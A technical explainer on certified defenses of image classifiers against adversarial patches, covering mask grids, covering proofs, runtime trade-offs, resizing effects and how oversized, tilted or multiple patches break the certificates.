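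They measured the times on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, one image at a time. One prediction took 16.7 ms, so 672.4 ms is enough for about 40 predictions. That is only slightly more than the 36 in the first round, so most clean images need no second round. Certifying an image takes all 666 predictions, or about 11 seconds at that speed, but a tester does this only once per test image.

Clean accuracy barely changes because double masking can still return the correct label when a few predictions are wrong. A larger mask set adds predictions, which makes an image harder to certify. It can also make the clean label slightly more reliable, because a stray wrong label is less likely to pass the second round of masking.

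Adding masks can't protect every image, because each mask must be at least as large as the patch it hides. Xiang and colleagues show ImageNet pictures in which a 32-pixel square hides the whole object. Certified accuracy was generally higher for large objects and varied by class, from 100% for hamsters to 4% for the Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed.

### Larger patches and overestimated patches

Xiang and colleagues also kept the number of masks at 36 and increased the patch size. The mask sizes in this table come from the budget formula.

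| Patch side | Mask side | Share of the image under one mask | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 8.2% | 62.1% |
| 64 | 90 | 16.1% | 46.1% |
| 112 | 130 | 33.7% | 20.5% |

A 112-pixel patch is half as wide as the image. Two masks of the size it requires can hide nearly two thirds of the image, yet the classifier still passes all 666 tests on a fifth of the images. Clean accuracy stays above 80% at this patch size, but it falls to 0.1%, no better than guessing, when the patch is 192 pixels wide and each mask hides 77% of the image.

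In a related test, the real patch stayed at 32 pixels while the defender assumed a larger one. Xiang and colleagues report that clean accuracy hardly changed and certified accuracy fell gradually as the assumed area grew to four times the true area. They describe the overall effect as small.

Overestimating the patch's area fourfold, at the far end of that range, lowers certified accuracy by about 16 points. The patch bound is then 64 pixels, so the defender uses the 90-pixel masks from the table above. The test for two-mask correctness depends only on the masks and the clean image, not on the size of the real patch, so certified accuracy must be about 46.1%, the same as for a real 64-pixel patch. That is still well above the 26.0% that the best earlier defense reached with the correct patch size.

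Some of that loss comes from the test rather than the defense. The 90-pixel masks start at most 27 pixels apart, and each hides a 32-pixel patch at 59 positions along an axis. Most patch positions are therefore covered by several masks, and only the four corner masks cover positions that no other mask covers. An image can fail one of the 666 tests and still be safe from every 32-pixel patch. The finer test based on reliable masks could certify some of these images, although it gives no improvement on the standard grid.

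### Separating mask size from mask count

In the sweep from 4 to 36 masks, each mask became smaller, which makes the classifier's task easier, but the number of predictions that must all be correct rose from 10 to 666. The sweep measured only the net effect of these two changes.

The geometry does not guarantee that the net effect will be positive. The grids in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) come closest to such a guarantee. For a 39-pixel patch, the paper compares nine masks of 100 pixels with 36 masks of 69 pixels. Along each axis, the large masks start at 0, 62 and 124, and the small ones at 0, 31, 62, 93, 124 and 155. Every small mask lies inside a large one, so any pair of small masks hides only part of what some pair of large masks hides.

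Showing a real network more of a picture can make its answer worse, so an image certified with the nine large masks may not be certified with the 36 small ones. Saha and colleagues point out that a mask also adds long straight edges to the picture, and that the position of these edges can influence the prediction. A network could therefore pass all 45 tests with large masks and fail one of the 666 with small masks.

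With a 32-pixel patch, not every mask in the 36-mask grid fits inside a mask in the nine-mask grid. For example, one mask in the 36-mask grid covers pixels 33 to 96 along an axis. In the nine-mask grid, the first mask covers pixels 0 to 95 and the next starts at pixel 65, so neither contains it.

Comparing grids built for different patches can roughly separate the two effects. The comparison is valid because two-mask correctness doesn't depend on the patch. All the figures below are for ImageNet and a vision transformer trained with PatchCleanser's usual method. The nine-mask figure comes from Saha and colleagues, and the others come from Xiang and colleagues.

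| Masks | Mask side | Pairs to pass | Patch the grid was built for | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 10 | 32 | 44.3% |
| 36 | 130 | 666 | 112 | 20.5% |
| 9 | 100 | 45 | 39 | 52.5% |
| 36 | 90 | 666 | 64 | 46.1% |
| 36 | 64 | 666 | 32 | 62.2% |

Increasing the number of masks from 4 to 36, with almost no change in mask size, lowers certified accuracy by about 24 points. Shrinking the 36 masks from 130 pixels to 64 then raises it by about 42 points, which leaves the net gain of 18 points seen in the original sweep. The nine-mask row also suggests that adding masks lowers certified accuracy, since more images are certified with nine 100-pixel masks than with 36 masks of 90 pixels.

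This comparison is approximate, but the differences between the experiments would not explain a gap of 24 points. The masks in the 4-mask grid and the 130-pixel grid differ in size by two pixels, and the experiments may have used different images. The two research groups also trained their networks separately, though their results for the same 36-mask grid differ by only about one point (58.1% and 59.0% for a 39-pixel patch).

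The extra masks also cover different parts of the image. A 2 × 2 grid has a mask in each corner, while a 6 × 6 grid has several near the middle, where the object usually is. Saxena and colleagues found that, on road signs, masks over the center caused many times more errors than masks at the border. Some of the 24 points may therefore come from harder mask positions rather than from the number of tests.

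The published results don't show whether certified accuracy would eventually fall if the defender kept adding masks. Beyond 36 masks, each mask shrinks slowly while the number of pairs rises steeply, so the harm from more pairs could outweigh the benefit of smaller masks.

### CertMask's mask-size sweep

Lyu and colleagues varied the mask size in CertMask while keeping six masks over each patch. They report that a vision transformer's certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from about 76% with 40-pixel masks to about 62% with 120-pixel masks, while its clean accuracy stayed fairly stable. They don't give the patch size for this experiment.

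CertMask's certificate is disputed because its decision rule can return a wrong label without an alert. These figures probably measure one-mask correctness, which is how well a classifier labels images with one mask of a given size applied, rather than how many images the defense protects.

Read that way, the sweep suggests that mask size matters more than mask count. For a 32-pixel patch, CertMask's formula would give 4,704 masks at 40 pixels and only 48 at 120 pixels. With the largest masks, each image would face about one-hundredth as many tests, but the share of images that pass is 14 percentage points lower. Lyu and colleagues' earlier experiment kept the masks at 56 pixels and increased their number from 196 to 1,080, which lowered the reported figure by less than five points.

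For a ResNet, the reported certified accuracy was 68.5% with 56-pixel masks, 61.4% with 88-pixel masks and 54.3% with 120-pixel masks, a loss of about 7 points for each 32-pixel increase in mask size. Lyu and colleagues say these results are for a 2% patch, but the 68.5% figure matches their main result for a 3% patch, so the patch size is uncertain here too.

### How much the certificate understates

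Xiang and colleagues' attack study put PatchCleanser's accuracy on ImageNet under the best possible attack between 63.6% and 69.9%. The study also covered 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. The weaker attack tried one patch location, and the stronger one tried ten.

| Dataset | Correct under weaker attack | Correct under stronger attack | Certified | Uncertified images still correct under stronger attack |
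|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.2% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 63 of 364 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 93.7% | 90.2% | 35 of 98 |
| ImageNette | 98.5% | 97.3% | 95.4% | 19 of 46 |

The last column follows from the theorem, since no attack within the patch bound can break a certified image. On ImageNet, 636 of the 699 correctly classified images were certified and 63 were not. Certified accuracy on this sample is therefore at most 6.3 percentage points below PatchCleanser's accuracy under the best possible attack. For ImageNet images in general, sampling error makes that limit roughly 5 to 8 points.

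The true gap may be much smaller, because the attack targeted the undefended network. An attacker who targeted double masking would look for a pair of masks that gives a wrong label on the clean image and put the patch under one of them. The attack also used only ten random locations out of 37,249. The stronger attack broke 73 more ImageNet images than the weaker one, so there is no sign that the attacks had reached their limit.

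Comparing accuracy under attack with certified accuracy can be misleading when the attack is weak, as Saxena and colleagues' road-sign results show. With the defense, their ordinary ResNet-50 had an accuracy on attacked signs about 70 percentage points above its certified accuracy. When the model was trained on masked signs, the gap was 26 points (85.7% against 60.0%). Neither gap is a good estimate of how much the certificate understates robustness.

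Their attack used one random location and 100 rounds of optimization against the undefended network. That network still classified 76.6% of the attacked signs correctly, whereas the weaker ImageNet attack left the undefended vision transformer only 1.7% accurate. Most of the 70-point gap could therefore disappear under a better attack.

### Buying speed

A defense that needs 36 predictions is much slower than the network it protects, and the simplest remedy is to use fewer masks. PatchCURE, the later defense by Xiang and colleagues, saves time by splitting the network in two. It runs the first part once on the whole image, applies the masks to the resulting features, and reruns only the second part for each mask. The first part is designed so that each feature depends on a limited area of the image, which prevents a patch from affecting all of them.

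The PatchCURE experiments used ImageNet, a patch covering 2% of the image and an RTX A4000 graphics card. The vision transformer has 12 attention layers, and moving the split deeper into the network makes the defense faster.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
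| PatchCleanser, faster setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, split after 6 layers | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, split after 9 layers | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, split after 12 layers | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |

With the split after the last layer, the defense runs almost as fast as the undefended network and about 90 times as fast as PatchCleanser's most robust setting. This lowers certified accuracy by 17 points and clean accuracy by 4.

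For a smaller speedup, PatchCleanser's faster setting is the better choice. It is six times as fast as the most robust setting and loses only 6 points of certified accuracy. One PatchCURE version is slower, at 8.3 images per second, and has a lower certified accuracy, at 53.8%. Reducing PatchCleanser to four masks is less attractive. Its certified accuracy in the 2022 sweep was 44.3%, and PatchCURE matches that at nearly the full speed of the undefended network, though with lower clean accuracy. The 2022 network also had the advantage of extra training data.

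PatchCURE can also be used for detection. With the split after the last layer, it certified 64.7% of images at 196.8 images per second. Minority Reports certified 74.3% on the same hardware, but at 2.5 images per second.

Masking still slows classification considerably on a newer graphics card. On the RTX 2080 Ti, PatchCleanser with 36 masks took 40 times as long per image as the undefended vision transformer (672.4 ms against 16.7 ms). On the newer A4000 both were faster, but PatchCleanser's most robust setting took 61 times as long (460.6 ms against 7.5 ms). The slowdown depends on the classifier as well as the card, since the two experiments used differently trained networks, which may have needed the second round of masking more or less often.

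### Changing the training and keeping the masks

Training can raise certified accuracy without adding predictions at run time. By default, PatchCleanser trains its classifier with Cutout, which covers random parts of the training images. Xiang and colleagues placed two 128-pixel squares at random on each 224-pixel image. They compared networks trained with and without Cutout, using the same 36 masks to certify both. The patch covered 2% of each ImageNet image and 2.4% of each image from the other datasets.

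| Dataset and network | Certified accuracy without Cutout | With Cutout |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 41.6% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 39.4% | 78.8% |
| SVHN, vision transformer | 18.4% | 71.7% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 0.9% | 65.3% |

SVHN has the same problem as road signs, because a mask can hide the part that distinguishes one digit from another. Without Cutout, the ResNet classifies 96.6% of clean images correctly with the defense in place, but the defense certifies almost none of them.

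Saha and colleagues improved on Cutout with Greedy Cutout, which tries each mask on a training image and keeps the one that produces the largest error, as measured by the training loss. It then looks for a second mask that, combined with the first, produces the largest error. With 36 masks this takes 71 predictions, compared with 666 to check every pair. A faster version first picks a difficult mask from a set of nine larger ones and then searches only the four smaller masks inside it, which reduces the total to 26 predictions.

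The main results use the faster version. The next table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for a patch 39 pixels wide, which covers 3% of the image. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from vision transformers.

| Network | 9 masks, Cutout | 9 masks, Greedy Cutout | 36 masks, Cutout | 36 masks, Greedy Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 45.8% | 51.2% | 50.9% | 56.6% |
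| Vision transformer | 52.5% | 57.7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 49.8% | 53.6% | 55.0% | 59.4% |

For all three networks, training with Greedy Cutout instead of ordinary Cutout raised certified accuracy by about 4 to 6 points with the same masks. Going from 9 masks to 36 with ordinary Cutout raised it by about as much. The vision transformer certifies 57.7% of images with Greedy Cutout and 9 masks, and 58.1% with ordinary Cutout and 36 masks. A defender could therefore use a quarter of the masks and lose only 0.4 points of certified accuracy, though clean accuracy would drop from 83.1% to 81.1%.

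The improvement comes from choosing difficult masks, not just from training on the defense's masks. When Saha and colleagues picked the defense's masks at random, the vision transformer's certified accuracy with 36 masks was 58.3%, almost the same as with Cutout. The benefit also depends on the patch size. For a patch covering 1% of the image, Greedy Cutout raised the same network's certified accuracy only from 65.2% to 65.6%.

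For road signs, Saxena and colleagues used a baseline network with no occlusion training, although PatchCleanser normally includes Cutout. Ordinary Cutout raised a ResNet from 0.9% to 65.3% on house numbers, so it might have produced much of the gain on road signs too. A comparison with a road-sign network trained with Cutout would show how much their masks, which favor the center of the sign, add.

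## Image resolution, resizing, and masks placed on features or tokens

The grids so far were built for 224-pixel images, but cameras take much larger ones. A larger image doesn't need more masks if the patch grows in proportion. If we double the standard example to n = 448 and p = 64 and keep six masks per side, the budget formula gives s = ⌈385/6⌉ = 65 and m = 64 + 65 − 1 = 128. The 36 masks again cover every patch position, and each still hides 8.2% of the image.

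The number of masks rises only if the defender keeps the old stride in pixels:

| Image side, n | Patch side, p | Stride, s | Mask side, m | Masks | Share of the image under one mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 32 | 33 | 64 | 36 | 8.2% |
| 448 | 64 | 65 | 128 | 36 | 8.2% |
| 448 | 64 | 33 | 96 | 144 | 4.6% |
| 448 | 64 | 1 | 64 | 148,225 | 2.0% |

Relative to image size, a stride of 33 pixels on the larger image is about the same as a stride of 17 on the smaller one, and both require 144 masks.

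The minimum number of masks per side is ⌈(n − p + 1)/(m − p + 1)⌉. If the patch is a seventh of the image's width and the mask two sevenths, then n = 7p and m = 2p, and the fraction is (6p + 1)/(p + 1). This is always less than 6 and approaches 6 as the image grows, so six masks per side are enough at any resolution. Very small images can need fewer because the "+1" terms matter more when p is small. For example, five per side are enough when n = 28, p = 4 and m = 8.

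### The cost of one prediction

Each prediction takes more computation at a higher resolution. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, usually 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. A 224-pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens, and a 448-pixel image gives 784. Most of the network's arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so it increases fourfold, while the attention step, which compares every token with every other, grows sixteenfold. Thirty-six predictions at the higher resolution therefore take at least as much arithmetic as 144 at the lower one.

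The number of predictions can also be a poor guide to the total computation. In PatchCURE, Xiang and colleagues count 17.6 billion operations per image for an undefended vision transformer and 1,205 billion for PatchCleanser's most robust setting, equal to about 68 full predictions. PatchCURE with the split after the last layer also classifies many masked copies, but its total still rounds to 17.6 billion because each copy reruns only a tiny final step.

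Defenders often shrink the image before classifying it to avoid the extra computation that high resolution requires. The patch shrinks too, but by a slightly smaller factor than the image.

### Resizing spreads the patch

The covering proof requires the clean and attacked images to match at every pixel outside the patch when the defense applies the masks. If the attacker changes the image before resizing, the two images may no longer match there, because resizing mixes neighboring pixels.

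CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and Xiang and colleagues enlarge them to 224 pixels, a factor of 7, with bicubic interpolation. This method computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of the original pixels less than two pixels away along each axis. A patch 5 pixels wide becomes a block 35 pixels wide, but it also affects pixels around the block.

Suppose the patch covers original pixels a to a + 4. The center of enlarged pixel j lies at position (j + 0.5)/7 − 0.5 on the original grid, and the patch can affect that pixel only if this position is between a − 2 and a + 6. That range is 8 original pixels long, or 56 enlarged pixels. An enlarged pixel is centered exactly at each end, but the patch has zero weight there, so it can affect only the 55 pixels in between, from 7a − 10 to 7a + 44. The patch therefore reaches ten enlarged pixels beyond the block on each side.

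In the common version of bicubic interpolation (with a coefficient of −0.5), the first pixel outside the block takes about 41% of its value from the patch, and even the tenth can change by about two of the 255 steps between black and white. A change that small will rarely affect a classifier's prediction, but it is enough to make the two masked images different, which voids the proof.

The PatchCleanser code from Xiang and colleagues resizes each image to 224 × 224 pixels as it loads it, then applies the masks. For CIFAR-10, the commands set the patch size to 35 pixels for the 2.4% patch and 14 pixels for the 0.4% patch. These are exactly 5 and 2 pixels multiplied by the resize factor of 7, with no allowance for interpolation.

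For a 35-pixel patch, the code builds 66-pixel masks that start at pixels 0, 32, 64, 96, 128 and 158. If the attacker changes original pixels 4 to 8 along one axis, the change affects enlarged pixels 18 to 72. The mask at 0 ends at pixel 65 and the mask at 32 starts too late, so neither hides the whole effect. By the same check, a single mask hides the whole effect at only 15 of the 28 patch positions on an axis. In the full image, that is 225 of 784 positions, or 29%.

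This matters only if the attacker edits the image before it is enlarged. If the attacker places a 35-pixel patch on the enlarged image, the masks cover it and the published certified accuracy of 89.1% holds. If the attacker edits the 32-pixel original, the proof doesn't apply to most patch positions, although this doesn't show that an attack there would succeed. The later PatchCURE paper avoids the ambiguity by stating that the patch is on the resized image. Its 32-pixel patch would be about 4.6 original pixels wide, so an attacker couldn't produce it by editing whole pixels of the original.

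A real sticker is in the scene before any resizing takes place, so a deployed defense has to allow for the spread. There are two simple ways to do it for CIFAR-10:

- Apply the masks to the 32-pixel image and enlarge each masked copy. With p = 5 and six masks per side, the stride is 5 and the mask is 9 pixels wide, the same grid that Saxena and colleagues use for road signs. Once a mask hides the patch, the clean and attacked copies are identical, and they stay identical when enlarged. Each mask hides 7.9% of the image.
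- Keep the masks on the enlarged image and raise the patch bound to 55 pixels. The masks grow from 66 to 83 pixels, and each hides 13.7% of the image instead of 8.7%.

Masking before enlargement is the better choice, since the masks hide less and the only extra work is resizing 36 small images.

Shrinking an image spreads the patch only slightly. Software that halves an image's width usually widens the bicubic filter to four original pixels on each side of the new pixel's center. A patch 64 pixels wide in a 448-pixel image can then affect a region up to 36 pixels wide in the 224-pixel version, instead of 32. Raising the patch bound to 36 pixels widens each mask by three pixels, to 67, and the number of masks stays at 36.

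### How many features a patch can reach

The same question arises when a defense puts its masks inside the network. A convolutional network turns the image into a feature map, a coarser grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers computed from one area of the image, called the cell's receptive field. To hide the patch, a mask on the feature map has to cover every cell whose receptive field includes any of the patch's pixels.

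Let each receptive field be r pixels wide, and let neighboring fields start d pixels apart. A field that starts at pixel a touches a patch that starts at x when

x − r + 1 ≤ a ≤ x + p − 1.

This range contains p + r − 1 consecutive pixels. Since fields start every d pixels, at most

⌈(p + r − 1)/d⌉

of them can start in it. Xiang and colleagues use this formula in PatchCURE to turn the patch bound in pixels into a patch bound in cells. After that, the covering proof works as before, with cells in place of pixels. PatchCURE moves its masks one cell at a time by default, so each mask needs to be only as large as the group of cells the patch can affect.

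PatchGuard++ is an earlier detection defense of this kind. Xiang and Mittal built it on BagNet-33, a network designed to have small receptive fields. The fields are 33 pixels wide and start 8 pixels apart, so a 32-pixel patch can affect at most ⌈64/8⌉ = 8 cells along each axis. A 224-pixel image fits 24 fields along each axis, so an 8 × 8 mask has 17 × 17 = 289 possible positions. The defense extracts the features once and reuses them for every mask. According to Xiang and Mittal, Minority Reports on CIFAR-10 takes 100 times as much computation as PatchGuard++.

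PatchGuard++ uses the usual detection rule, except that it ignores masked predictions whose confidence is below a threshold τ. An image gets a detection certificate if every masked prediction is correct and has confidence above τ.

The threshold τ has the same trade-off as in Minority Reports. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.3 raised certified accuracy for detection from 28.0% to 45.4% but reduced clean accuracy from 62.9% to 56.1%. Much of the remaining loss comes from the network itself. Even with the newer training used for PatchCURE, an undefended BagNet-33 classifies only 73.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 83.7% for a vision transformer.

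Resizing affects these masks too. Xiang and Mittal enlarge CIFAR-10 images to 192 pixels, so a 5-pixel patch becomes a 30-pixel block and can reach 8 cells per axis. If the enlargement is bicubic and happens after the attack, the patch affects 48 pixels and can reach 10 cells per axis, so an 8-cell mask would be too small.

### Masks on tokens

A vision transformer's tokens come from non-overlapping 16-pixel squares, so r and d are both 16. A 32-pixel patch can therefore touch up to ⌈47/16⌉ = 3 tokens along each axis, or nine in all. It touches only two along an axis when it lines up with the squares, which happens at 13 of the 193 starting positions. The maximum per axis is three for patches up to 33 pixels wide and rises to four at 34 pixels.

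Moving a mask of 3 × 3 tokens one token at a time takes 12 × 12 = 144 masks. With 4 × 4 tokens and a stride of two, 36 masks are enough. These masks are 64 pixels wide, as in PatchCleanser's standard grid, but they start at pixels 0, 32, 64, 96, 128 and 160, which lines them up with the tokens. They also cover 33-pixel patches, which the standard grid doesn't.

PatchCensor, the detection defense from Huang and colleagues, masks tokens instead of pixels. It changes the attention step so that the other tokens do not attend to those in the masked region, and otherwise processes the image normally. It repeats this for a covering set of regions and applies the usual detection rule.

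Masking tokens works only if the network ignores the masked tokens in every layer. If it ignored them just in the first layer, the other tokens could pick up the attacker's information in the second.

Huang and colleagues use a standard pretrained transformer with no further training, because transformers cope well with missing blocks. They report 81.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet alongside the 67.1% certified accuracy for detection. The 81.8% includes correctly labeled images that trigger a false alarm, so it isn't comparable with the clean accuracies for Minority Reports or PatchGuard++. Only 67.1% of clean images get the right label without an alarm.

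The evaluation also includes patches covering up to 25% of the image. The largest is 112 pixels wide and can touch 8 of the 14 tokens along each axis. Moving an 8 × 8 mask one token at a time takes 49 masks, fewer than for the small patch, but each mask removes about a third of the tokens.

Masking can't begin after an ordinary attention layer, because by then every token may contain information from the patch. In the layers before the split, PatchCURE therefore lets each token exchange information only with others in its own group, so the patch can affect only the groups it touches. The next table shows three ways of grouping the tokens, with the split after the last layer. The accuracies are from Xiang and colleagues, for ImageNet and a 32-pixel patch. The other figures follow from the counting argument, with masks just large enough to hide the affected groups.

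| Tokens in a group | Receptive field in pixels | Most tokens the patch can affect | Masks needed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy (recovery) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 32 × 32 | 16 of 196 | 36 | 71.3% | 46.8% |
| 14 × 1 | 224 × 16 | 42 of 196 | 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% |
| 14 × 2 | 224 × 32 | 56 of 196 | 6 | 78.3% | 44.2% |

Larger groups let each token use more of the image, which raises clean accuracy. They also let the patch affect more tokens, so the masks have to be larger. For a 32-pixel patch, these two effects nearly cancel out, and certified accuracy changes little with group size. Xiang and colleagues find that the version with 14 × 2 groups loses certified accuracy fastest as the patch grows.

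### Small windows instead of masks

De-randomized smoothing, a recovery defense that Levine and Feizi published in 2020, shows the classifier only a small window of the image at a time and takes a vote over all the window positions. Its proof therefore needs an upper limit on how many windows touch the patch, whereas a masking proof needs at least one mask that hides the patch.

As with receptive fields, a window b pixels wide that moves one pixel at a time touches a p × p patch at p + b − 1 positions along each axis. A square window therefore touches it at (p + b − 1)² positions in the image. Full-height columns move only horizontally, so the count is still p + b − 1.

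In the worst case, the attacker moves all of those votes from the true label to its closest rival, and each one shrinks the lead by two. Huang and colleagues therefore certify a prediction when the lead is at least 2(p + b − 1)² votes for square windows, or 2(p + b − 1) for columns. An attack could reduce a lead of exactly this size to a tie, so that lead is enough only if the tie goes to the true label.

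For a 5-pixel patch on a CIFAR-10 image and columns 4 pixels wide, the attacker can influence 8 of the 32 votes, and the true label needs a lead of 16. If only two labels receive votes, a split of 24 to 8 is just enough.

A window can also be seen as a very large mask. In a 32-pixel-wide image, a window that keeps a 4-pixel-wide strip visible hides the other 28 columns, wrapping around the edge where necessary. A 28-pixel mask hides a 5-pixel patch at 28 − 5 + 1 = 24 starting positions, so 24 of the 32 windows hide the patch, which is why a simple vote can recover the label. In PatchCleanser's standard grid, often only one mask in 36 hides the patch, so the defense needs its second round.

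The drawback is that each vote relies on very little of the image. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, de-randomized smoothing has a clean accuracy of 44.4% and certifies 14.0% of images for recovery. It also takes 920.9 billion operations per image by Xiang and colleagues' count, compared with 4.1 billion for one run of a ResNet-50. The ratio is about 225, which is consistent with one run for each of the 224 column positions.

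Certified accuracy depends on the size of the object as well as the size of the patch. Huang and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 pictures, padded them back to 32 pixels and retrained the network, without changing the bound on patch size or the 4-pixel columns. As the pictures got smaller, fewer columns contained enough of the object to identify it, and the top label's lead in votes shrank. When the pictures were shrunk to 20 pixels wide, the typical lead fell below the required 16 votes and certified accuracy dropped sharply.

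## Patches that break the size, shape or number assumption

A patch can exceed the patch bound because of resizing or because the defender set the bound too low. Suppose the defender builds the standard grid for 32-pixel patches (n = 224, m = 64, s = 33) and the attacker uses a 40-pixel patch. Each mask then hides the patch at m − p + 1 = 25 starting positions along an axis instead of 33. The six masks together hide 150 of the 185 positions per axis. Over the whole image, the grid hides the patch at 22,500 of 34,225 positions, or 66%.

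No single mask fully covers a 40-pixel-wide patch that starts at pixels 25–32, 58–65, 91–98, 124–131 or 157–159. For example, a patch that starts at pixel 25 ends at pixel 64, but the first mask ends at pixel 63 and the second starts at pixel 33.

The next table shows what the same grid does against other patches.

| Side of the real patch | Positions hidden per axis | Share of positions in the image |
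|---|---|---|
| 32 | 193 of 193 | 100% |
| 33 | 188 of 192 | 95.9% |
| 40 | 150 of 185 | 65.7% |
| 48 | 102 of 177 | 33.2% |
| 64 | 6 of 161 | 0.1% |

A single extra pixel voids the certificate, because the certificate has to hold for every position. With a 40-pixel patch, an attacker who knows the grid will pick one of the 11,725 positions that no mask fully hides. In the worst case, the attacker controls all 36 one-mask predictions and can make them all "cat", so double masking returns "cat" without a second round. A real attack might well fail, since one mask hides 81% of the patch even at the worst position, but the proof no longer rules out success.

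The proof still holds at the other 22,500 positions, so if the clean image has two-mask correctness, double masking returns the true label for a patch at any of them. That would help against a sticker placed at random.

The defender couldn't detect the mistake from test results, because the certified accuracy is the same whatever patch the attacker uses. Xiang and colleagues list the need for a conservative estimate of the patch among PatchCleanser's limitations.

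A defender can easily underestimate the size of a patch seen through a camera. A sticker that looks 32 pixels wide from 10 meters looks 40 pixels wide from 8 meters, so the defender has to set the bound for the shortest distance at which the system must work. Raising the bound to 40 pixels gives a stride of 31 and 70-pixel masks, each hiding 9.8% of the image instead of 8.2%. Overestimating the size lowers certified accuracy somewhat, but the proof still holds.

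### Tilted and stretched patches

An upright rectangular mask hides a patch of any shape exactly when it hides the patch's bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains the patch. To hide the patch, the mask must cover its leftmost, rightmost, top and bottom pixels, and any upright rectangle that covers those pixels also covers the bounding box. The covering proof therefore works for any shape if the side lengths of the bounding box replace p.

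A square of side p tilted by an angle θ has a bounding box with sides of length p(cos θ + sin θ). At 45 degrees, a 32-pixel square has a box 45.3 pixels wide, so it needs a bound of 46. The standard grid fully hides a patch of that width at only 41% of positions. Even a tilt of one degree widens the box to 32.6 pixels, so it needs a bound of 33. If the box doesn't line up with the pixel grid, the patch can touch one more pixel along each axis.

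With six masks per side, a bound of 46 pixels gives 75-pixel masks. When the square is at 45 degrees, about half of its bounding box is empty, but the mask has to cover the empty corners too.

Area alone is therefore not enough to state a patch bound. A round sticker with the same area as a 32-pixel square is about 36 pixels across, so it exceeds the bound. A strip of 16 by 64 pixels also has the same area, but the standard grid hides it at only 6 of the 161 positions along its long side. The grid hides the strip at every position along its short side, so it hides the strip at 3.7% of all positions in the image.

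### Six rectangles that cover thousands

A defender who knows only the patch's area can still get a guarantee against upright rectangles. Xiang and colleagues consider every rectangle that takes up at most 1% of a 224-by-224-pixel image, or 501 whole pixels. These range from a horizontal line one pixel high and 224 wide, through a 22-pixel square, to a vertical line. A single box big enough to hold any of them would cover the whole image, but each one fits inside at least one of six smaller rectangles.

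Let the patch have height a and width b, so that a × b is at most 501. The proof divides the patches by height:

- If a is at most 5, the patch fits inside a rectangle of 5 × 224.
- If a is from 6 to 12, then b is at most 501/6, which rounds down to 83, and the patch fits inside 12 × 83.
- If a is from 13 to 23, then b is at most 38, and the patch fits inside 23 × 38.
- If a is from 24 to 39, then b is at most 20, and the patch fits inside 39 × 20.
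- If a is from 40 to 84, then b is at most 12, and the patch fits inside 84 × 12.
- If a is 85 or more, then b is at most 5, and the patch fits inside 224 × 5.

Every height belongs to one of these cases, so every allowed patch fits inside one of the six rectangles. The defender builds an ordinary grid for each rectangle and combines the six grids into one covering mask set.

The instructions that Xiang and colleagues published with their code use a stride of 32 for this experiment. The covering formulas then give these masks:

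| Rectangle (height × width) | Mask | Number of masks | Share of the image under one mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 224 | 36 × 224 | 7 | 16.1% |
| 12 × 83 | 43 × 114 | 35 | 9.8% |
| 23 × 38 | 54 × 69 | 42 | 7.4% |
| 39 × 20 | 70 × 51 | 42 | 7.1% |
| 84 × 12 | 115 × 43 | 35 | 9.9% |
| 224 × 5 | 224 × 36 | 7 | 16.1% |

That makes 168 masks and 14,196 pairs, compared with 666 pairs for the standard grid. The pairs have to mix shapes because the defender doesn't know which rectangle the attacker used. In one test, for example, a horizontal band and a vertical band cross in the middle of the picture.

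Xiang and colleagues tested the combined set with a vision transformer on 500 random images from each dataset. The baseline defends against a single square patch that covers 1% of the image.

| Dataset | Certified accuracy, 1% square | Certified accuracy, any 1% rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.2% | 49.8% |
| ImageNette | 96.6% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 82.6% |

On ImageNet, 92 fewer of the 500 images get a certificate. With so few images, each ImageNet figure could be off by about four percentage points, but the drop is much larger. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the long bands from that of the extra pairs. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.2% to 85.4%, which can happen with a larger mask set.

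The code also contains an unused list of eight rectangles, from 9 × 224 to 224 × 9. By the same argument, these cover every upright rectangle that takes up at most 2% of the image.

Neither list covers tilted rectangles. A strip 3 pixels wide and 160 long has an area of 480 pixels, less than 1% of the image. Tilted 45 degrees, its bounding box is about 116 pixels on each side, and none of the 168 masks is that large in both directions. Such a strip could therefore void a certificate that covers every upright rectangle of the same area.

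### Several patches at once

Two adjacent patches may fit under one mask, but two in opposite corners have a bounding box as large as the image, so the defender needs a separate mask for each. If a mask set contains, for any single patch, a mask that hides it, then for any two patches it contains a pair of masks that hides both. In general, for any K patches, some combination of K masks hides them all.

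Double masking then works as before, with a combination of K masks in place of each single mask. The second round adds another K masks, so a recovery certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every combination of up to 2K masks.

With 36 masks and two patches, there are 82,251 ways to choose four masks if the same mask can appear more than once. Many of these choices are equivalent, since using mask A three times and mask B once hides the same pixels as using each twice. Counting equivalent choices only once reduces the number to 66,711. The table gives these reduced counts for the standard grid of 64-pixel masks. The times assume 16.7 milliseconds per prediction, as in the earlier PatchCleanser measurements.

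| Patches | Most masks at once | Combinations to check | Time per image | Most of the image hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 666 | 11 seconds | 16% |
| 2 | 4 | 66,711 | 19 minutes | 33% |
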